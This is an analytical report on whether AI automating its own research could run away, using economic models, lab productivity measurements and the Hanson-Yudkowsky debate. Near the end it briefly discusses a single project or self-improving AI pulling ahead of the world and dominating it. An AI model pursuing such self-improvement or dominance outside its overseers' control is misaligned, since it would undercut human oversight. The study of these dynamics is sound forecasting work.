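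By contrast, a delay of constant length makes the speed-up gradually fade. If every step takes three months longer, the steps take 11, 9 and 7.5 months. They keep getting shorter but never fall below three months, so there is no finite date by which all of them are complete. For any delay in AI research, it matters which of these two descriptions fits better, and the answer may change over time. A training run that takes three months because the developer wants the largest possible model can be shortened, but the wait for a machine to be built may be harder to shorten.

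Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar result in a different way. In his model, an improvement in AI raises research productivity only after a delay. He defines the recursive reproduction number, R, as the ratio of this boost to the extra difficulty of the remaining research. An extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1 and to a smaller one if R is below 1. The delay doesn't appear in R, so it doesn't affect which of these happens.

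The time for one round of the loop limits its pace. However many people and chips a laboratory adds, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by a factor of at most R per round. With R = 1.5 and a round of half a year, that is a factor of 2.25 per year. If the round shortens to three months, it is about 5. Burtsev chose half a year for his simulations because it seemed plausible, and nobody has yet measured R. The result is useful mainly because it shows that, at least in this model, a shorter round can raise the limit and more resources can't.

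### The three AI loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could improve itself. The first, the software loop, is another name for the laboratory loop. The other two make more or better chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do all the physical work, from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

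The table gives Forethought's rough estimates. The percentages are the chances that progress accelerates once AI does all the work in a loop, without accounting for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The last column shows how much each loop could raise effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software, before nearing physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay in one round | Chance that this loop accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the faster loops | Room for improvement |
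|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model, days to months for later adjustments | 50% | 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 75% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | About 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth, 14 with all the sun's energy |

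Loops with longer rounds are more likely to accelerate, so a short loop is not necessarily a strong one. For software, r is close to 1, the threshold for acceleration. For chip technology, r is about 5, well above the threshold, although it would be lower if only the thinking doubled and not the equipment.

The argument that chip production would accelerate needs hardly any data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. If the robots also improve robot technology even slightly, output more than doubles and the loop accelerates. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past. The argument's weak point is its starting condition that robots can do every job in the supply chain, because robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

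The estimates of room for improvement are even rougher. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 computing operations, while a person learns with about 10^24. AI could therefore improve by five factors of ten before it learns as efficiently as people do. Forethought adds another seven for how far software could go beyond the brain, but that number is a guess. The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was worth roughly three factors of ten, so with twelve available, the software loop alone might bring about four more leaps of that size.

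A short loop can use up this room quickly. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace twelve factors of ten would take twelve years. Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, about 100 times the recent pace. Twelve factors of ten are about 40 doublings, so software would then reach its limit in about 40 days.

A weak feedback loop with short rounds can stay well ahead of a strong one for years. Suppose a software loop takes three months per round. It improves its technology by 20 percent in the first round, but each gain is a fifth smaller than the last, so the next two are 16 and 12.8 percent. A factory loop gains a steady 20 percent per round, but each round takes two years. After one year, the software loop has improved its technology 1.7-fold, while the factory loop hasn't finished a round. The software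 loop's total improvement eventually levels off near 2.6-fold. The factory loop reaches 2.5-fold after five rounds and 3-fold after six, so it takes the lead at the end of year 12. If its rounds took ten years, it would take the lead at the end of year 60.

The loops also affect one another, which this example leaves out. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on it from their own staff. Advances in software could then shorten the delays in the chip loops. How much they shorten them depends on how far software gets before it fades, and Forethought describes three possible courses:

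- Neither software nor chip technology is enough for acceleration. Progress speeds up only when robots build chip factories, slowly at first, and it eventually becomes extremely fast.
- Software accelerates quickly but slows down after about three factors of ten. The chip loops take over later, starting somewhat slowly.
- Software improves by six factors of ten or more within months, and the technology that results shortens the delays in the chip loops so much that they start fast, before software has noticeably slowed.

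The slowest part of a loop might set the pace of the whole. Even in software, some improvements need physical experiments, and chip research depends partly on basic materials science, which can take a very long time to reach a factory. Forethought replies that these parts contribute only a little to progress now. Chip designers, for example, can often have a new design printed without refitting a factory. This reply is convincing for the early years but less so for later ones, because the slow parts would matter more once the quick improvements had run out.

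### Retraining as a floor for the software loop

Training is the longest unavoidable wait in the software loop. Developers can improve a finished model in days with better instructions or tools, but larger gains usually require training a new one from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much retraining would slow AI research that no longer needs people.

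The effect of training time on the pace of progress depends on whether developers use gains in training efficiency to build more capable models or to shorten training runs. In Forethought's central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To halve the length of the whole round, developers must also halve the training time, which uses a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore continues but takes about 20 percent longer.

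The extra doubling has a larger proportional effect when acceleration is rapid. With Chan and colleagues' exponents from the previous section, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Retraining raises this to 3.6, an increase of almost 40 percent. In Forethought's most aggressive case, retraining raises the number from one to two.

Forethought also built a simple simulation, which starts on the day AI takes over all AI research. At that point, software efficiency is doubling roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half the compute goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table shows how many months the model's curve takes to reach infinity.

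| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of progress | Without retraining | With retraining, if the first training run took 100 days | With retraining, if it took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes a software intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. Forethought concludes that the explosion would probably take at least ten months, unless developers had already shortened their training runs or could make large gains without retraining.

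The theoretical calculation assumes that developers can use each doubling of efficiency to halve the training time. This works only if they can spread the training over enough chips, and Forethought says that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. The simulation feeds new training into the model continuously, so its rounds have no minimum length and its curve can reach infinity at a finite date. If rounds did have a minimum length, Ord's theorem would rule out those dates, and the months in the table would be useful only for the early part of the curve.

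### How long a round takes now

Training runs were getting longer up to about 2025. Epoch AI examined 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that their training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It expected this growth to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because longer runs would no longer make economic sense.

The nine months come from a tradeoff over when to start training. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and use more compute, or start later with better algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. That makes g about 1.4 per year and the best run about 8.6 months long.

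If software efficiency doubled every month, as in Forethought's simulation, the same formula would give a best run length of only about six weeks. Developers would then have a strong reason to shorten their runs as progress sped up, which supports Forethought's milder estimates of the slowdown. The lengthening of runs since 2020 is weak evidence of a minimum run length, because runs were still shorter than the point beyond which developers would have done better to wait and start later.

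A training run is only part of a round. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the run that produces a finished model as the last step of a long process, after companies have run experiments of various sizes, generated artificial data and trained models they never release. Shorter training runs would shorten a round only as far as these other steps allowed.

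Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can make a round look shorter than it is. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on one index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the typical leader held it for about seven weeks. Those models came from competing companies whose rounds overlapped, so no single company needed to complete a round in seven weeks.

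Release dates for individual companies have a different problem, which is that many releases in 2026 were cheaper or more specialised versions of existing models. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (roughly "Why do AI models keep coming out one after another?"), found that Anthropic released a leading model every 46 days on average in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half, up to September. OpenAI's average rose from 46 days to 51. But the gaps between entirely new models hardly changed at either company. If those gaps are a fair guide, rounds of the loop did not get much shorter in 2026, even as AI did more of the research.

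Companies know far more about their own rounds than outsiders can learn from release dates. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, separately for the main stage of training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

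## How directly better AI becomes more AI research

A laboratory could complete a round of the loop every week and still speed up very little if each new model did hardly any more research than the last. Filan's comparison of machine learning with breadmaking was about this possibility.

Pass-through measures how directly a better technology leads to more research. It is the percentage by which research effort rises when the technology improves by 1 percent. It is close to zero for bread and about 1 for a technology that does all of its own research, though it can be higher.

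Many technologies fall in between because they help make themselves. The November 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *Iron Makes Iron* uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input to its own production. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. But a key input can still have a low pass-through. Nobody could design a modern chip without computers, yet making a computer 1 percent faster probably increases the designers' research output by much less than 1 percent.

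### Multiplying the links

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a graph. Each point is a quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency or AI capability, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps to produce the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, and a loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Growth accelerates without outside help if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

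The simplest graph for AI has two loops. In the first, past improvements affect how easy the next one is to find, and this loop has strength 1 − β in the Jones equation. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this second loop the core feedback loop.

Suppose β is 0.5, so the loop through past improvements has strength 0.5. In the first section's example, the elasticities were 0.5 from efficiency to capability and 0.6 from capability to improvements, which multiply to give the core loop a strength of 0.3. The total is 0.8, so progress gradually slows. It would accelerate if the elasticity from capability to improvements rose above 1. But if 1 percent more efficiency made AI only 0.1 percent more capable, that elasticity would have to rise above 5.

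Nobody has measured all of these elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine everything that goes into research (people, AI systems and computing power for experiments) into one quantity, research effort, and assume that all of it meets the same diminishing returns. This lets them use r, which researchers have estimated from past data. If research effort rises by m percent whenever efficiency rises by 1 percent, then effort is proportional to A^m, and the Jones equation becomes

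growth rate of A = constant × A^(λm − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λm is larger than β. Since r = λ/β, this is the same as

r × m > 1

Here m is the pass-through. In the simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, m is 1, and the condition is again r > 1.

While people still do part of the work, m is probably lower, so r has to be higher. If m is 0.5, r must be above 2. Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 is enough only if m is above 0.72. Chip technology, with an r of about 5, would need an m of only 0.2, but its steady pace over several decades suggests that better chips never added even that much to chip research.

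Pass-through can also be above 1 if better algorithms make each AI researcher more capable as well as letting it run on less compute. Forethought raised its estimate of r from 1.4 to 2.8 for this reason. Keeping r at 1.4 and using a pass-through of 2 would have given the same result.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent observed

In AI research, pass-through has two links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds research effort. To quantify these links, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

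The first step is to estimate the returns to research, r. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while AI companies' staff and their computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. Technology and research effort grew at about the same rate, so r is about 1.

To link efficiency to capability, they compare models trained with different amounts of compute. Each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on the index. In their equation this is an elasticity of 6.5, so 1 percent more compute adds 0.065 points. They assume that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

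There is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort a point of capability adds, so they calculate how much it would have to add. If r is 1, pass-through has to be above 1. An efficiency gain of 1 percent, worth 0.065 points, must therefore raise research effort by more than 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

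The comparison with experience covers about a year, starting in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15 percent per point, they would have been about nine times as productive.

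On these figures pass-through is about 0.56, so the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in r. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the requirement would fall to about 8 percent per point, and the observed 9 percent would be just enough. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on r being near 1, or on the fourfold figure being too high.

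### The fourfold figure

This estimate is probably too high, because it relies on people's own estimates of how much they would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes a survey of 130 Anthropic employees in which the typical respondent also estimated a fourfold gain. Over roughly the same period, the amount of code engineers merged per day rose eightfold. Anthropic noted that both figures probably overstate the true gain.

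Much of the extra code may be worth little. A researcher with a coding agent can produce charts, tests and small tools that were not worth an afternoon of work before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

Even a true fourfold gain for employees would not quadruple research effort, since research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues say that research output tends to increase by less than the gain on people's own tasks, but the 9 percent figure does not account for this. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. If research effort grows with the cube root of labour, as that share suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only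 about 60 percent.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) guesses that AI progress would be twice as fast if research labour were about five times as fast. On that guess, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of progress and would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold, which the paper finds very hard to believe. The gap between these estimates shows how little anyone knows about how faster research labour affects AI progress.

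Technical workers reported smaller gains from AI, of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, in another survey. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran it in early 2026. Not all of the workers were AI researchers, so the comparison is loose. The table applies several possible gains to the same 16 points of capability, with r set to 1.

| Gain in productivity | Extra research effort per point | Pass-through | How many times too weak |
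|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold, with labour as a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

The first row, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, is the most favourable to acceleration. They call the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate" and use it to show that the loop falls short even with so generous a figure. That argument is convincing for the period up to spring 2026, as long as r is not far above 1.

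### How much of the research AI does

The calculation averages over more than a year in which AI's role changed quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effort added per point to rise over time. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could do almost nothing useful in a laboratory.

Code is the best-documented part of the change. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

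Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own models do, including work other than coding. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution with no person involved.

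Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at AL4, which AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is not full autonomy. More than 90 percent of work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for such measurements and may be relying on AI to judge AI's work. The rise is too large for measurement errors to explain fully, but the exact level is less certain.

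OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff before June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher had used coding agents only modestly in January but by then was using more than $600 worth of AI per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it started at 1 percent or less.

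These figures measure what companies put into AI research, not what they get out of it. They may even make the returns to research look worse. More agents mean more research effort, so r would be lower than before if algorithms didn't improve faster as a result. Cunningham and colleagues left the 100-fold rise out of their estimate of r because they didn't know what share of the total budget it represented.

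Staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have also kept rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR investigation in which employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in autumn 2026 that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This doubling meets the 15 percent requirement if the newer model scores no more than about five points higher than Mythos 5.

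This is the best sign so far that the loop might be near the threshold, but it has the same weaknesses as the fourfold figure. The estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and they concern labour, not research effort as a whole. Outsiders have little to check them against. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

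Chan and colleagues say that gains from newer AI systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so it is not independent support.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues that same month imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

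Part of the difference comes from the evidence. Naam gives more weight to OpenAI's records of what its agents did than to what employees thought they had gained. The agents succeeded without help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80 percent at about 15 minutes. In METR's tests of coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent success rate at three hours, and a rule of thumb based on the Epoch index gives about four hours for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The task length at which agents succeeded 80 percent of the time was therefore about one-sixteenth as long in real research at OpenAI as the benchmark trend implied.

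Naam accepts that the tasks are not the same. The records also probably understate what agents could do, because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded alone. They are still a better guide to agents' contribution than benchmarks, because they come from the work itself.

Naam also expects less from full automation than Cunningham and colleagues, whose model puts a fully automated laboratory exactly at the threshold when r is 1. He argues that diminishing returns at each step would remain. For a fully automated loop to be 5 to 10 times too weak with a pass-through of 1, r would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2. That is lower than the estimates for the US economy as a whole, which are among the lowest published. A shortfall that large is plausible only if extra AI researchers add much less than extra human researchers have.

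Naam made a similar argument a month later in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He found that running more agents in parallel solves problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones, and that these gains diminish very quickly. He admits that the experimental data are thin.

Numbers from Cunningham and colleagues alone also give Naam's range. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals that input's elasticity. So if 10 percent of the budget goes on running AI researchers, 1 percent more AI labour adds 0.1 percent to research effort. Existing estimates imply that one point on the Epoch index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI labour, so a point adds 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. The requirement is 15 percent, so the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak.

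The match may be a coincidence, because the 10 percent is only an illustration and no company publishes the real share. But it suggests why the two estimates differ. The 9 percent figure rests on the assumption that all research effort has grown as much as employees say their own output has. A lower figure follows if AI labour is still a small share of research inputs. For the period up to spring 2026, a severalfold shortfall seems more likely than one of less than twofold.

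It may not stay right for long. If AI labour took half the budget, a point would add 7.5 to 15 percent, and the top of that range is the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold rise could be from 0.1 to 10 percent of research compute, or from 0.5 to 50 percent. Few unpublished numbers would do more to settle the disagreement than the actual share, although a company that wasted compute on unproductive agents would make its feedback loop look stronger than it was.

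### Tasks that resist automation

Having AI do a large share of the work does not guarantee a high pass-through, because the remaining work can hold everything up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up only one part of a process has limited benefit.

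If AI does a share s of the work and does it k times as fast as people, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. With s at 80 percent it can never be more than five times as fast, however large k becomes. The table adds the pass-through that follows if a 1 percent improvement in the technology makes AI 1 percent faster at the tasks it already does.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Pass-through | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Pass-through |
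|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 0.29 | 4.8 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 0.66 | 16.8 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 0.91 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Making AI faster at the same tasks increases total output but lowers pass-through, because the human part takes up a growing share of the time. Once AI is 100 times as fast as people, leaving the last 1 percent of the work to humans cuts pass-through in half. Letting AI do more kinds of tasks raises pass-through. Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 requires a pass-through of 0.72, which only three of the eight cases reach.

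The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that research always needs the same mix of tasks and that AI's share of the work stays fixed as AI improves. A laboratory could change the mix by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about one. In practice, a better model also takes on new tasks as well as doing old ones faster, which further increases research effort. For this reason, Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress could still run away while some tasks resist automation, as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

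For now, the hardest tasks to hand over to AI seem to be deciding what to work on and keeping a long project on course. High-level planning made up a very small share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August 2026, although every category of research work had grown since January. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that resist automation to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's findings as showing that AI was speeding up the company's research but could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

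AI models' research judgment is improving too. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. The models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Business Standard describes an experiment in which people chose an unsolved safety problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress on it in about a week, while a team of AI agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work.

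The last step to full automation is so important because it would add so many researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Such companies now employ thousands. If efficiency kept improving at the current pace, this AI workforce would then grow 100-fold within months or years. The United States took about seven decades to expand its human research workforce that much.

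### Growth spurts that stall

AI may do a large share of the research and still improve only some parts of the technology. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which the loop is strong enough to accelerate growth for a while and then weakens.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Each round of the loop halves the cost of that process.

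| Round | Process AI improves | Other process | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50m | $50m | $100m | |
| 1 | $25m | $50m | $75m | 33% |
| 2 | $12.5m | $50m | $62.5m | 20% |
| 3 | $6.3m | $50m | $56.3m | 11% |
| 4 | $3.1m | $50m | $53.1m | 6% |

AI still halves the cost of the process in round 4, as it did in each earlier round. But that process is now a small part of the total cost, so improving it barely raises overall efficiency, and the whole feedback loop weakens as a result. Training can never become more than twice as efficient this way. A spurt can also end because the process AI improves is close to its own limit, as low-level code may be.

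A growth spurt would look like self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted. Outsiders would need to know which parts of the technology were improving to tell the two apart, and companies rarely publish this. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking its results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Gains confined to easily checked work would suggest a spurt.

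Better algorithms also let the same chips run more agents, which can look for further improvements. The comparison of 15 and 9 percent leaves out this separate loop. Since the strengths of loops add up, it could push the total past the threshold even if the core loop fell short.

A METR experiment from July 2026 suggests that this loop was weak at the time. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Their early improvements were cheap, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and further spending on them kept producing gains for much longer. The agents' results came from a single run on a small model, and newer systems may get further.

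## How far AI research depends on computing power, data and outside contributions

A laboratory that automated all of its research could have as much intellectual labour as its chips could run. It would still need chips to test ideas, data to train on, and useful ideas from people elsewhere. In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether one project could improve quickly without much help from the rest of the world. Their posts, along with a second debate from 2011, appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

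### One project against an economy

Hanson considered tools that help people improve other tools. Sometimes these form a cycle, in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the cycle is short and the help is substantial, all the tools in it improve quickly for a while. Hanson thought that such bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a company, UberTool, that found a promising cycle, kept the main improvements to itself and planned to emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

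The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

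Yudkowsky was astonished by the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI. In his view, progress had always come from a process that itself hardly changed. Evolution has produced better animals, which have rarely improved evolution in turn (sexual reproduction is one exception). Human brains make discoveries faster than they used to because each discovery opens the way to others, but their structure is much the same as in the first farmers.

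An AI that could redesign itself would improve the researcher as well as the research. Yudkowsky described this as a feedback loop in which the AI's results would increase its ability to get further results. He argued that a weak AI would make no progress, just as a chimpanzee could not rewrite its own brain, while a strong enough one would improve along a curve that past economic growth could not predict. He also argued that returns need not collapse, because evolution did not seem to need exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence.

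Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's theory should fit the past. The arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar proportions, while the theory implied that the first change was by far the largest. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places before industry without much effect. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which a small economy could not support. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's account of history, but it can't settle how a feedback loop with no historical precedent would behave.

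*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that such a loop would either fade or run away. Steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. In the growth equation, that means a p of exactly 1. But growth also looks steady for a long time when p is close to 1. A thousandfold improvement lowers the growth rate by 29 percent if p is 0.95 and raises it by 41 percent if p is 1.05. Even a trillionfold improvement changes it only about fourfold. If the technology has a ceiling, a loop could reach it while growth is still roughly steady, an outcome Yudkowsky considered improbable.

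A reader of the post argued that an AI could find existing knowledge on the internet but would have to test its own hypotheses, and that some tests need equipment like the Large Hadron Collider.

In their 2011 debate, Hanson compared a secret project that takes over the world to Captain Nemo inventing submarine technology with a few companions. He thought that a mind, like a city, owes its power mostly to its contents and much less to its design. He argued that a better-planned city in the desert would not draw people away from New York, and that an AI in a basement would be far behind unless it could inherit what people already knew. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans but do no science, so a small difference in design can matter enormously. He added that AI projects of the time shared little code, and so did not look like parts of a trading economy.

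Hanson was right that AI would draw heavily on existing human knowledge. As Chan and colleagues note, AI progress has relied heavily on internet data and examples from human experts. But this reliance also weakens his conclusion, because a single company can now train one model on a large part of what people have written.

### Yudkowsky's request for a model

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that both sides replace such comparisons with equations for how much extra thinking an AI gets by reinvesting its thinking in itself. Each side would also say which historical facts would refute its curve.

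He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led, on average, to k new neutrons that could do the same. With k at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of the fragments of split atoms. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

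Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- If k is below 1, even millions of brilliant AI researchers achieve little, because each gain costs exponentially more thinking than the last.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- If k is far above 1 on quick improvements alone, one AI improves itself rapidly before it needs any new chip factories.

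Delayed neutrons in a nuclear reactor illustrate how outside inputs could matter to AI research. They can sustain a chain reaction that would otherwise die out, but they also limit how fast it grows. Similarly, if the software feedback loop is slightly too weak to sustain itself, a slower supply of new chips could make up the difference, but growth would be only as fast as the chips allowed. How much a laboratory gains from thinking alone depends on whether thinking can replace experiments.

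### What 100 times as much labour is worth

The simple model of full automation, in which r above 1 is enough for acceleration, includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Some newer models do the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves shortages of compute for training and experiments to future research.

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, companies use σ percent more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits the process. A common formula for total research effort, with equal weights on compute (K) and labour (L), is

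effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose AI gives a laboratory 100 times as much research labour while its compute stays the same. Compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, so effort does too. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L), and effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98. The table shows other cases.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Limit, however much labour |
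|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu work out what σ implies for a laboratory that has automated its research but can't get more chips. If σ is above 1, progress runs away when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1, so r must exceed 2 if that share is one half. If σ is below 1, progress runs away only if ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause runaway progress.

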